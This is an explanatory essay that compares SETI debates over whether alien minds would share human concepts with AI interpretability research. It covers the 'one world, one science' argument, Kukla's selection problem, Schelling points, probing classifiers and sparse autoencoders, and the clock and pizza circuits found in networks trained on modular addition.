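# What SETI debates about alien minds teach about interpreting AI systems

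## SETI and AI interpretability: the background

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, is the branch of astrobiology that looks for signs of technology beyond Earth. It also covers how people could understand a message from another civilisation, or write one that the other civilisation could understand. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system and how that produces the system's behaviour. Researchers in both fields have to ask whether a mind with a different origin from ours, or a machine that does some of a mind's work, would divide up the world in a way that humans could follow.

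People in both fields have noticed the resemblance. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, Charbonneau (2024) describes an afternoon in 1971 when the first US–Soviet SETI conference discussed artificial intelligence, though mainly its possible effects on the world. More recently, a doctoral student writing for Oxford's Department of Computer Science called a question in AI interpretability a "close cousin" of the problem of recognising alien communication (*What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*).

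### Why astronomers had to ask about alien concepts

Wright, Sheikh and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature*, define the "intelligence" in SETI's name as the ability to engineer technology that astronomers might detect. The definition itself assumes nothing about how aliens think, so a species could meet it and still reason in ways that baffle us. *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of Study* (2018) calls this definition functional and concedes that the word "intelligence" carries many human associations.

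The first SETI experiment already relied on an assumption about alien minds. On 8 April 1960, the astronomer Frank Drake pointed an 85-foot radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby Sun-like stars. He could listen at only one frequency at a time and chose 1420 megahertz, at which hydrogen emits. Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, so, according to *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (Vakoch, 2014), Drake hoped that astronomers on other worlds would also know the frequency and treat it as a meeting place. His choice assumed that they had something like our concept of hydrogen and would find its frequency an obvious one for making contact. The telescope picked up no alien signal.

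Astronomers could detect a signal without being able to tell what it meant. To catch a faint transmission, a receiver may have to add up what it collects over a long period, and Vakoch points out that this can smooth away the rapid fluctuations that carry the content. Even if the content survived, asking the senders to explain it would be slow. In *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a talk from 1965, the cryptologist Callimahos put the nearest advanced civilisation at probably 100 light years away or more, which means at least 200 years between a question and its answer. An anthropologist in an unfamiliar village can point at a dog and wait for a word, and the scholars who deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in Greek. A SETI researcher could count on neither kind of help and would have to start from whatever concepts sender and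 receiver already shared, so the field could not put off asking what those concepts might be.

Social scientists and humanities scholars, who were best placed to discuss alien minds, were slow to join the SETI debates. A 1961 meeting at Green Bank brought together astronomers, physicists, a biochemist, an engineer and a specialist in dolphin communication, but nobody from the social sciences or humanities, as the historian Steven Dick notes in a chapter of Vakoch's volume. A year later an anthropologist and a mathematician, Robert and Marcia Ascher, argued in *Nature* that human prehistory could serve as a model for contact. Two anthropologists and a historian attended the 1971 conference. From the 1980s the anthropologist Ben Finney used the history of deciphering Egyptian and Mayan inscriptions to challenge SETI's assumptions. Anthropology has tended to contribute cases like these, in which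 humans struggled to understand other humans.

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that aliens would think in ways similar to ours because every problem-solver works under limits of space, time and materials. He also asked whether any word means precisely the same thing to two people, a question philosophers were already debating. If this is uncertain even for people, "sharing a concept" needs a definition before anyone can say whether aliens or machines share concepts with us.

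### From a photograph to a concept

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A network that sorts photographs of animals, for example, might receive a small colour photograph, 224 dots by 224 with three colour values each, as a list of 150,528 numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on. The last layer gives one score per species, and the network's answer is the species with the highest score.

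In symbols, a layer turns an incoming list *x* into *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds fixed offsets and *f* is the simple rule. The list *h*, called the activation, contains the numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input.

The weights start out random. During training, a procedure compares the scores with the correct label, adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many photographs. Nobody writes a rule about snouts or stripes. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the early layers of vision networks still learn to detect edges and textures, while deeper ones recognise objects and scenes. Language models work on the same principle, but they take in text and predict the next piece of it. A researcher can print every number in such a system and still not know what the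 numbers mean. "We don't know what makes a language model tick," the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025).

One way to interpret the numbers is to look at which inputs the network treats as alike. If the animal sorter is given pictures of a terrier on grass, a terrier on a sofa and a cat on grass, an early layer may produce the most similar activations for the two pictures with grass, while a late layer may do so for the two terriers. "Representation" here means the way a system encodes inputs, as shown by which ones it treats as alike. The definition works for brains as well as networks because it doesn't require any particular neuron to match any particular unit.

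Researchers use the word "represent" in stronger and weaker senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into three levels. At the weakest, an internal state represents anything about which it carries information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second level, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or in a form that the system could readily use. The signal leaving the retina contains the information needed to tell a dog from a cat, but not in a readily usable form, because the brain has to do much more processing before that information is easy to read out. At the third level, the system actually uses the information, and this affects its behaviour. The paper doesn't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research.

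A concept is a reusable way of grouping things or situations that helps a mind or system predict or act. The weakest sense, carrying information, is too weak to identify concepts. By that standard the raw photograph would have the concept of a dog, since its 150,528 numbers contain everything the network will learn about the animal. A better test requires that something in the activations separate dogs from other animals across photographs new to the network, and that later layers rely on it. A researcher can check the second condition directly by altering that part of the activation and seeing whether the answer changes.

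*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a further puzzle, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a horse in bad light sets off the same internal state as a dog, we need a reason to say that the state means "dog" and the system made a mistake, rather than that it means "dog, or horse in bad light" and the system was right. A common answer for animals is that the state means whatever it tracked in the past when relying on it led to success. Training gives the animal sorter a roughly similar history, since corrections adjusted its weights to make the state respond to dogs and not to horses. But many groupings would have scored equally well on the training photographs, and the network may have learned one that differs from ours on untested pictures. "The network has the concept of a dog" is therefore often shorthand for the weaker claim that its grouping has agreed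 with ours so far.

### Two ways of looking for concepts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the animal sorter registers stripes, although its labels name only species. The researcher can train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen human concept from the network's activations. To do this, the researcher marks a few thousand photographs as striped or plain, records the activations for each, and fits a formula that scores striped animals high and plain ones low. If the formula also works on new photographs, the activations contain information about stripes in a form that is easy to extract. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls what else follows "less obvious".

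A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. It also learns the dictionary itself, so the researcher does not have to choose a concept in advance. The researcher then looks at the photographs whose activations use one entry most strongly and tries to name what they share. These might show zebras, tigers and the bars of a cage, which suggests "stripes", but for some entries the photographs may have nothing in common that anyone can see.

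We could know which concepts are active in a system and still not know what it is representing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

SETI and AI interpretability share the question of when one mind's concepts can be expressed in another's. It helps to treat a concept as a rule for sorting situations. A machine's concept is then expressible in human terms if people can combine concepts they already have into a rule that sorts situations in nearly the same way and is short enough to use. Without the limit on length, almost any concept would be expressible, if only as an enormous list of cases. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos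 and Kim (2025) accept that some description in ordinary language may exist for any machine concept, but they doubt that a long and cumbersome one would help communication much.

Arguments about this question tend to slide between three different claims.

1. The two minds have the same concepts.
2. Each mind's concepts can be translated into the other's.
3. We could find the translation.

The first claim is the strongest one about the minds themselves. Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two partly overlapping sets, and they expect that a close look would reveal differences even within the overlap. The second claim can be true when the first is false. For example, the animal sorter might have a single category for animals photographed against snow. English has no word for that category, but the phrase "animals photographed against snow" translates it accurately.

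The third claim depends on the interpreter's situation as well as on the two minds, and it can be false even when the other two are true. Scholars still cannot read Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, or the rongorongo script of Easter Island. The archaeologist Kathryn Denning, in Vakoch's volume, considers such cases the best linguistic analogies for an alien message. The people who wrote these scripts had human bodies, lived on this planet, and no doubt had concepts of water, parents and death. A translation surely exists, but the surviving evidence has not been enough to find it.

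One can also be hopeful about the third claim while giving up the first. Callimahos allowed that an alien's thinking "may be entirely different from our own" but still thought we would have a good chance of understanding a recognisable signal, because a clever sender could design it to teach its own meaning. The argument that everyone lives under the same physics supports the first claim, but it needs further steps to establish the third. A failed search inside a network also does not show that the concept is missing, because the network may hold it in a form that the researcher's method cannot read.

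### Where the two cases differ

In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis each used a thought experiment to ask how an interpreter could work out what a person believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter may use only the person's behaviour, whereas Lewis's has every physical fact about them. Someone studying a neural network is close to the position of Lewis's interpreter. Someone studying an alien signal has less evidence than Davidson's interpreter, because the signal is a single stretch of behaviour from a sender whose body and surroundings nobody can observe.

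| | An alien sender | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What the interpreter can observe | A signal, possibly without its content | Every weight and every activation |
| What the interpreter can alter | Nothing | Any weight, activation or input |
| Asking a question | Decades to millennia for a reply, if one comes | Seconds, as often as needed |
| Source of its concepts | A separate evolution and history | For most networks, pictures and text that humans made |
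| Help from the other side | Perhaps a message designed to be understood, perhaps none | Activations that nobody designed for a reader |

Two of these entries need qualifying. Only those who hold a model's weights have full access to it. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so an outside researcher who can only type questions and read the answers is in Davidson's position, although the model will answer far more questions than a person would. Some networks, such as those that learned chess or Go by playing against themselves, took much less from people.

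The first three rows concern whether we could find a translation, and there interpretability researchers have a large advantage. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes treating AI models much as biologists treat laboratory animals, as systems to perturb and observe, which nobody could do to a sender a hundred light years away. The fourth row concerns whether the concepts are the same, and there networks are a poor stand-in for aliens. A network trained on a large part of what humans have written may share our concepts because it learned them from us, which would tell a SETI researcher very little about a mind that had never been exposed to human writing.

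## Whether one universe leads every intelligence to one science

An alien that had never encountered human writing could not have learned its concepts from us, so any concepts we share must have a common source. SETI researchers have usually taken that source to be the universe itself. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this argument with Drake in the mid-1970s, in Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They expected alien biology to differ from ours but thought that alien science and engineering "may be quite similar", since any civilisation with interstellar radio "must contend with the same laws of physics, astronomy and radio technology".

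The philosopher Nicholas Rescher named this reasoning "one world, one science". Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. Any species that can signal between the stars must know those laws.
3. Species that know the same laws will recognise each other's versions of them.
4. Species that recognise each other's science have a topic on which to start a conversation.

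If all four premises hold, humans and aliens could learn to talk to each other by starting from science and mathematics, however little else they have in common. People who make this argument usually state the first two premises but leave the other two implicit.

Sagan and Drake had already put the argument into practice on the plaque that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried out of the solar system. Rosenthal (2016) explains in *The Pioneer Plaque* that the key to the design is a drawing of two hydrogen atoms in different energy states. Hydrogen passing between those states gives off radio waves about 21 centimetres long, and a small tick between the two atoms marks that length as 1. The binary number 8 appears next to the figure of a woman, so she is 8 × 21 = 168 centimetres tall. A finder who knew physics might well have measured the 21 centimetres already, but physics does not include the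 rule that a tick between two drawings means "call this length 1", and a finder who misses the rule can't work out the height. Rosenthal still expects alien natural laws to be "exactly the same as our own", a much stronger claim than "may be quite similar".

### From the same laws to the same physics

The evidence that the laws of physics hold everywhere is about as strong as any in science. The physicist Daniel Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, notes that distant galaxies seem to obey the rules that apply here. Researchers have even confirmed the second law of thermodynamics, first worked out with primitive engines and flasks of gas, in black holes that merged more than a billion light years away. Whiteson objects to the further inference, made by Sagan and many other physicists, that everyone must discover these laws. Astronomy can't support that inference, because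 astronomers have only one scientific tradition to look at.

Technology doesn't guarantee science either. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* points out that the Egyptians built pyramids through practice, accident and cultural memory, thousands of years before anyone had a mathematical theory of materials. Radio SETI can only detect civilizations that have radio, so a better test would be people who had radio but lacked the relevant physics. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, describes three. Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up radio signals from Mars, and Marconi heard the letter M in Morse code. They were working at frequencies of a few kilohertz, which cannot get through the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that none of them knew existed.

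Interstellar radio takes more knowledge than Marconi had. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024), a design for a new interstellar message, assumes readers with a deep understanding of electromagnetism, optics, engineering and mathematics, because anyone without it could not detect the message. That seems a fair minimum, but a species could meet it and still know little about genes, earthquakes or the inside of an atom. So we can assume only that signalling species know enough about radio, not that they know "the laws".

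The philosopher Norman Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, doubts that aliens would recognise our version of the science they know, and uses the concept of mass to show why. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that Newton's mechanics doesn't have to rest on mass, length and time, the three basic quantities students are taught. Under Newton's law of gravity, a body of mass *M* gives anything at distance *r* an acceleration *a* = *GM*/*r*², where *G* is a constant. If we choose units in which *G* equals 1, then *M* = *ar*². An acceleration is a length divided by a time squared, so mass becomes a length cubed divided by a time squared and no longer needs a unit of its own. Another system took water as the standard of density and expressed mass as a volume. An alien textbook using either system would describe the same falling stone without mentioning kilograms.

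Swartz goes further and suggests that aliens might calculate orbits without our concepts of mass, length or time, but he gives no example of such a mechanics, so this is only a possibility. He bases his other case on the history of quantum mechanics. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger and Werner Heisenberg produced two versions of the theory, one built on wave equations and the other on matrices, which are grids of numbers with their own rules of multiplication. Each could do so only because earlier mathematicians had developed the tools he needed. Swartz imagines two civilisations that each invented one of these kinds of mathematics and never the other. If they exchanged their physics, neither would understand the other's message or even realise that it was mathematics. Physicists soon showed that the two theories were equivalent, so a translation existed all along, but the people who found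 it already understood both kinds of mathematics.

These examples reflect Swartz's view of history, in which aliens are about as likely to produce a Newton as a Beethoven. Defenders of inevitable progress often mention that Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton, but Leibniz had no concept of mass or of universal gravitation. Non-Euclidean geometry appeared some two thousand years after Euclid. This evidence, however, covers only a few thousand years of one species. Sagan and Drake thought a civilisation we contact would almost certainly be more advanced than ours, and over a million years the absence of one genius may hardly matter. But a million extra years also give a science more time to diverge from ours. Swartz admits that neither side can prove its case, since they draw opposite conclusions from the same history.

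The more modest claim that aliens will share our predictions survives all this. In *The Science Wars* (2023), a physicist falls back on it after failing to persuade the author that aliens will share our laws. The author accepts it but points out that the physicist has stopped talking about laws. The retreat is sensible, because aliens whose predictions fail will build antennas that don't work, but aliens who use different concepts will have no such trouble if those concepts predict equally well.

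### Rescher's objection: science has two parties

Rescher thought the argument left out the inquirers. In *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985), he described science as a transaction between nature and its inquirers. Even if nature is the same everywhere, the inquirers' bodies, senses, interests and history help determine which questions they ask and which concepts they build to answer them.

A species living in a dark ocean under a lid of ice would feel pressure and hear sound, but it would have no sky, and so no planets to track. Objects its members pushed would soon stop, and objects they let go of might rise as easily as fall. Even mass would look different to them, because anyone who pushes an object under water also has to push some of the water out of its way. A ball with the same density as the water therefore responds to a push as if it had one and a half times its mass. A long thin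 rod of that density responds as if it had twice its mass when pushed from the side, but shows hardly any extra when pushed from the end. The quantity they met every day would depend on an object's shape and the direction of the push. Mass as we define it depends on neither, so it might seem to them a strange abstraction, and they might reach it late or never, even though they would live under Newton's laws exactly as we do. They might also know far more than we do about turbulence.

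Other writers have imagined similar worlds. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, describes astronomers on Mercury. The Sun rises, stops, sets and rises again as seen from one longitude but behaves quite differently at another, so observers at the two places would start with incompatible cosmologies. Keaton (2017) invents a cold, dark "Planet Q" in *Science is indeed special*, a letter to *Physics Today*. Its microscopic inhabitants see single photons and feel single atoms, so their Umwelt, biologists' term for the part of the world an organism can sense and act on, consists of sudden jumps. A child there would first notice quantum behaviour, which humans discovered late and still find weird.

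The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Earth Philosophy*, calls this effect "planet-relativity": the content of a science depends on its surroundings, though its claims may be true for everyone. This does not make truth relative. The ocean-dwellers' physics and ours might overlap very little without contradicting each other anywhere.

Rescher drew the stronger conclusion that we must presume alien science to be beyond our intellectual reach, like the science of the remote future. The comparison supports his opponents more than him, because students now learn quantum mechanics in a few years from teachers and textbooks, though nobody in 1700 could have worked it out. We might likewise be able to learn alien science from a patient teacher even if we couldn't reconstruct it alone. Rescher's argument doesn't settle whether we could learn it from a message. Dunér, Parthemore and colleagues (2013),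 in *The History and Philosophy of Astrobiology*, give some reason for doubt, since how aliens communicate would also depend on their bodies, environment and history.

*Counting on Beauty* (2008) makes the best reply to Rescher, which is that SETI need only deal with aliens similar enough to us to build radio or laser transmitters. The ocean-dwellers, who have no sky and can't light a fire, will probably never build one. The paper argues that building a transmitter takes certain ways of thinking, and adds Minsky's point about the limits that every problem-solver faces. It concludes that technological aliens will think enough like us for us to understand them.

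The filter is real but weak. A working transmitter is evidence that its builders can predict how currents and waves behave, but much weaker evidence about the concepts they use to do so, as the case of mass shows. Evolution doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Some people infer that minds will converge because mammals and octopuses evolved similar eyes separately, but Swartz objects that such convergence is fairly rare and concerns organs rather than theories, and Djorgovski adds that these animals shared a planet. Djorgovski would prefer astronomers to look for signs such as the waste heat of enormous machines, since anything that uses energy must give off heat. That search needs very few assumptions about alien minds, but even if it succeeded completely, we might still have nothing to say to them.

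### Kukla's objection: a shared science is too large

Suppose Rescher is wrong, and aliens know all of our science in forms we would recognise. The philosopher André Kukla (2008), in *The One World, One Science Argument*, grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it would let the two species settle on a common topic. They would still face the selection problem, because they would share too many topics and neither would know which one the other had chosen.

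If the two species share exactly 1,000 topics and each picks one at random, the chance that they pick the same topic is one in 1,000. With 10,000 shared topics, the chance falls to one in 10,000, so more shared knowledge makes a match less likely. According to Universe Today's *Communicating Across the Cosmos 4*, astronomers hope that shared physics and chemistry could help decipher an alien message, as the Greek on the Rosetta Stone helped Jean-François Champollion decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. But Champollion had a particular Greek text to match against the hieroglyphs, and knowing Greek would not have helped him without it.

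Kukla considers four ways of narrowing the choice (fundamental laws, mathematics, radio and common conditions) and judges the problem intractable. Some of these fail worse than others.

**Fundamental laws.** There should be few of these, and every advanced science should arrive at them. Max Planck had a similar thought in 1900 about the units he built from the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the constant of quantum theory, which he expected to stay meaningful "for extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". The astronomer Jason Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, tried to turn those units into a list of places to listen. The Planck energy, *E*ₚ, is far too high for a usable signal, so Wright multiplies it again and again by the fine-structure constant α, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism:

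*E* = *E*ₚ × α*ⁿ*, for *n* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

At *n* = 13 this gives orange light, at *n* = 15 a microwave frequency of 26.16 gigahertz, and at *n* = 16 a radio frequency of 190.9 megahertz. Physicists elsewhere in the galaxy could agree on the same laws and still arrive at a different list, because there are many equally natural ways to use those laws. Wright lists the choices that went into this one. Physicists write Planck's constant in two ways that differ by a factor of 2π, and switching from one to the other changes every frequency on the list. Building α from the charge of a quark, which comes in thirds of the electron's, would make it nine times smaller. Another species might prefer half-integers for *n*. Wright concedes that there is no very strong argument for this list over others.

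Sagan and Drake suggested sending the first 30 prime numbers, which no known natural process would be likely to produce. The signal would tell the receiver that someone is there, but not which of the many possible mathematical topics comes next. There is some doubt about whether even this signal would work. Narens (1997) allows that technology needs ways of adding, multiplying and comparing magnitudes, but questions whether it needs the set of natural numbers. The paper describes a system that has the operations without the set.

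**Radio** is the most promising of the four, because two species that make contact by radio are certain to have it in common. The usual starting point is the hydrogen frequency of 1,420 megahertz. Sagan and Drake called it perhaps the most obvious choice, but warned that hydrogen's own emissions might make it too noisy to use. Wright remarks that an observational astronomer will find the frequencies of atoms and molecules obvious, while a theoretical physicist will prefer the constants of nature. If two professions on one planet disagree about what is obvious, another species may well disagree with both. Restricting the topics to radio engineering still helps, since cutting 1,000 topics to 50, for example, would improve the odds twentyfold.

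**Common conditions.** Any technological species presumably deals with stars, gravity, heat and chemical elements. The Pioneer plaque relied on this when it showed the Sun's position relative to 14 pulsars, the spinning remains of dead stars, which anyone in the galaxy with a radio telescope might observe. But the list of such shared conditions is very long, so it narrows the choice less than radio does, and Rescher's cases cast doubt on how many items belong on it.

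### Meeting without an appointment

Kukla's odds of one in 1,000 assume that both sides choose at random, and sensible people wouldn't. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this with two people who have to find each other in New York without having agreed on a place or time. Each does best to go where the other would expect, such as a famous landmark at noon. Game theorists call such a place a Schelling point, and Schelling's own examples included the proposal to search for aliens at the hydrogen frequency. Wright reports that when an American television programme staged the game in 2006, the players found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017) notes that Makovetskii in 1980, and Filippova and colleagues in 1991, arrived at the idea of Schelling points for SETI, apparently without knowing of Schelling's work.

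A sense of the obvious helps two species choose the same topic only if they find the same things obvious, and sharing a science doesn't guarantee that. Suppose each side has a favourite among the 1,000 topics, picks it half the time, and otherwise picks at random from the rest. If the favourites are the same, the sides match slightly more than one time in four, about 250 times as often as they would with no favourites. If the favourites differ, they match about one time in 1,300, which is worse than having no favourites. The players in New York knew the street map, but they had also seen the same films and New Year's Eve broadcasts, and Wright stresses how much their success owed to this common culture.

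A better approach is to cover many options instead of picking one. In 1960, Drake could listen at only one frequency at a time. The Breakthrough Listen project searches billions of channels at once, each 2.7 hertz wide, so a receiver can guess the sender's frequency less precisely, though someone must still decide which part of the spectrum to cover. Senders can also cover more than one option. If a sender covers 30 of the 1,000 topics and a receiver prepares for 30, the chance that they share at least one is about 60 per cent.

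The receiver is even better off when interpreting the content of a message. A recording doesn't go away, so the receiver can test it against all 1,000 topics, but needs a way to tell a true match from a lucky one. Suppose each topic could come in 1,000 notations, which makes a million candidate readings. Suppose also that a wrong reading has an even chance of fitting each binary digit of the message. With 20 digits, about one wrong reading will fit by luck. With 30 digits, the expected number drops to about a thousandth. With a long message, the receiver could therefore solve the selection problem by brute force, provided that the right notation is among the candidates.

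That proviso brings back Swartz's doubts about recognition, which Kukla set aside at the start and so can't take credit for. Kukla does show that two intelligences could share a science without sharing a topic, so the argument that living in one world makes conversation possible has a gap. But "intractable" seems too strong for a problem that more channels and longer messages can shrink. The harder obstacle is the premise that each intelligence would recognise the other's version of the science.

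Swartz would keep searching anyway. If alien mathematics and physics are not recognisably like ours, we will never find anyone by listening for radio signals, so a SETI researcher has to assume that they are, just as a cancer researcher has to assume that there is a cure to find. This is a good reason to act on the assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

### Shared knowledge and internal states

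An interpretability researcher can grant a network everything that Kukla grants the aliens and still face a similar gap. A network could take in the past positions of the planets and predict their future positions without error. It would have captured everything about gravity that the task requires, but it may have no internal number that stands for the mass of the Sun.

The orbits alone do not settle this. In Newton's equations the Sun's mass *M* affects the planets only through the product *GM*, so no record of their positions, however long, can separate *G* from *M*. The network might represent the product, which is the mass in units where *G* equals 1, the strength of the Sun's pull at some particular distance, or a mixture of several quantities that physicists have not named. All of these could give the same predictions, just as aliens could match our predictions without having our laws.

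Even two networks that use the same quantities can store them differently. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes none of the network's answers, and a layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves every answer the same. A researcher who knows which quantities a network uses to describe the planets therefore can't infer from that alone which units store them or on what scale.

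Unlike SETI researchers, someone studying an AI system that predicts orbits can change one of its internal numbers and check whether the predicted orbits shift as they would around a heavier Sun. But the researcher must first choose to test for a heavier Sun, and that idea comes from human physics.

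## Whether simple ideas such as arithmetic are found by every intelligence

A species' idea of mass may depend on whether it lives in air or in water, but it is hard to see how its surroundings could change 2 + 2. People who design messages to aliens therefore tend to start with numbers. The zoologist Lancelot Hogben proposed this to the British Interplanetary Society in 1952, and CosmicOS's *Astraglossa* (2014), a commentary on the lecture, reports no known earlier statement of the idea. Hogben's opening signal was the sum 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, with each number sent as a row of pulses. He expected that any beings who watch the sky and plan their lives around the seasons would have an abstract concept of number.

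That reasoning does not apply to a species that cannot see the sky, but Minsky's argument applies in any surroundings. He claimed that some ideas are so much simpler than the alternatives that every mind looking for useful ideas will find them first.

### Economics and sparseness

Minsky had two arguments. In the economics argument, he works out what a mind needs when space, time and materials are limited. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, about a quadrillion. A mind that stored whole scenes would therefore never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. It has to pick out parts of the scene that stay predictable while the rest changes, and these are objects. To control anything, it also has to work out which features help predict the results of its actions, and these are causes. Goals then let it decide how to use its time,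 especially once it can break a hard goal into easier ones.

Minsky imagines a critic who asks why aliens couldn't perceive everything at once, as a flowing whole. He replies that two such impressions would match only if the entire scenes were almost identical, which brings back the original problem. This is a good reply, but it shows only that aliens need objects of some kind. Aliens living in a dark ocean might divide their world into currents and pressure fronts, and have no use for most of the objects we name.

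According to Minsky's sparseness principle, when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical. A short list of rules can have endless consequences, but there are very few short lists. So if you alter one consequence of arithmetic, you are unlikely to find another short list of rules that produces the altered version.

He invites the reader to try building a number system without 4. Counting now runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The number two places after 2 is 5, so 2 + 2 = 5. That makes 5 an even number, along with 7 and 9. Next, 5 + 5 has to be 9, because 5 is now the fourth number and 9 is the eighth. The numbers have only been renamed, with the new 5 standing for the old 4, the new 6 for the old 5, and so on.

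Minsky next tries making two different numbers equal, such as 139 and 145. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, and then 4 + 5 = 3. He calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things, although clocks work this way with 12 in place of 6. His argument also depends on subtraction. A creature that counts "one, two, many" treats all numbers above 2 as equal and never contradicts itself, since many plus one is still many. Its system is simple and resembles arithmetic but isn't arithmetic, so arithmetic is less isolated than Minsky suggests.

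Marvin Minsky's experimental evidence came from work with his student Daniel Bobrow. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a list of rules such as "if the square is blank, write a mark and move right". Minsky and Bobrow wrote out the possible lists of rules one by one and looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did something interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over. Minsky named them A-machines and took them to be the beginnings of arithmetic. He thought that machines that count in a similar but different way would be so much more complicated that any brain would find many A-machines before it imagined one.

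This search was shallow. In one common format, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. The machines it found were also limited. The rule quoted above, together with "if the square is marked, move right", makes an A-machine that can lengthen a row of marks for ever but can't compare two rows, add them or stop at five. What counts as simple also depends on the equipment. Making a row longer is almost the easiest thing to do repeatedly on a tape, whereas on a dial it would be going round in circles.

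Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and said that, for brevity, he was making things sound clearer than they are. He assumed that the aliens would want to cooperate. He allowed that communication with minds far more advanced than ours may be infeasible, because his arguments may hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, while a species is still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings. He also expected sparseness to fail at some point even for ordinary minds, since complicated things can have all kinds of variations. He warned that introspection can't tell us which ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us but takes very complex machinery in the brain.

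### Adding on a clock

Researchers can now test sparseness in a way Minsky couldn't, by training a neural network on arithmetic and examining how it gets the answers. They usually use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. With 59 hours on the clock, 58 + 3 = 2. The network receives two symbols out of 59 and must produce a third. Nobody tells it that the symbols stand for numbers or what order they come in. It is trained on part of the table of 3,481 sums and has to fill in the rest. In this respect it is a better stand-in for an alien than a language model, which has been trained on a vast number of human sums.

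The first procedure researchers found, in work led by Neel Nanda, adds numbers as angles on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

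They then described networks that seemed to use a different procedure. These also place the numbers on a circle, but instead of adding the angles they take the point halfway between the two numbers. Take three pairs that add up to 1 on the dial. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, in the direction of half past twelve. For 11 and 2, it lies further out in the same direction. For 6 and 7, it lies near the rim on the opposite side, towards half past six. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this one line across the dial, and every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza procedure because the lines cut the dial into thin slices.

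It has a weakness that the clock procedure lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the exact centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but nothing distinguishes them. In symbols, the two procedures give each candidate answer *c* these scores, where *w* is the angle of one hour:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
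- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7. Networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle could be close together on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33 per cent of sums, and three together did so for 91 per cent.

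Zhong and colleagues could tell the procedures apart because the extra factor shows up in the scores. In that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The two kinds of network differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes to the next step. Training adjusted the attention only in the clock networks. This small change in design apparently produced a different way of adding, which counts against the expectation that one simple procedure will beat all its rivals.

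### Two accounts of the same shuffles

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) moves from clock arithmetic to rearrangements. Its networks received two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to name the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order of the two matters.

Mathematicians can assign each shuffle a grid of numbers so that multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks looked up the grids for the two shuffles, multiplied them and read the answer off the result. Adding angles on a clock is a special case, since rotations can also be written as grids.

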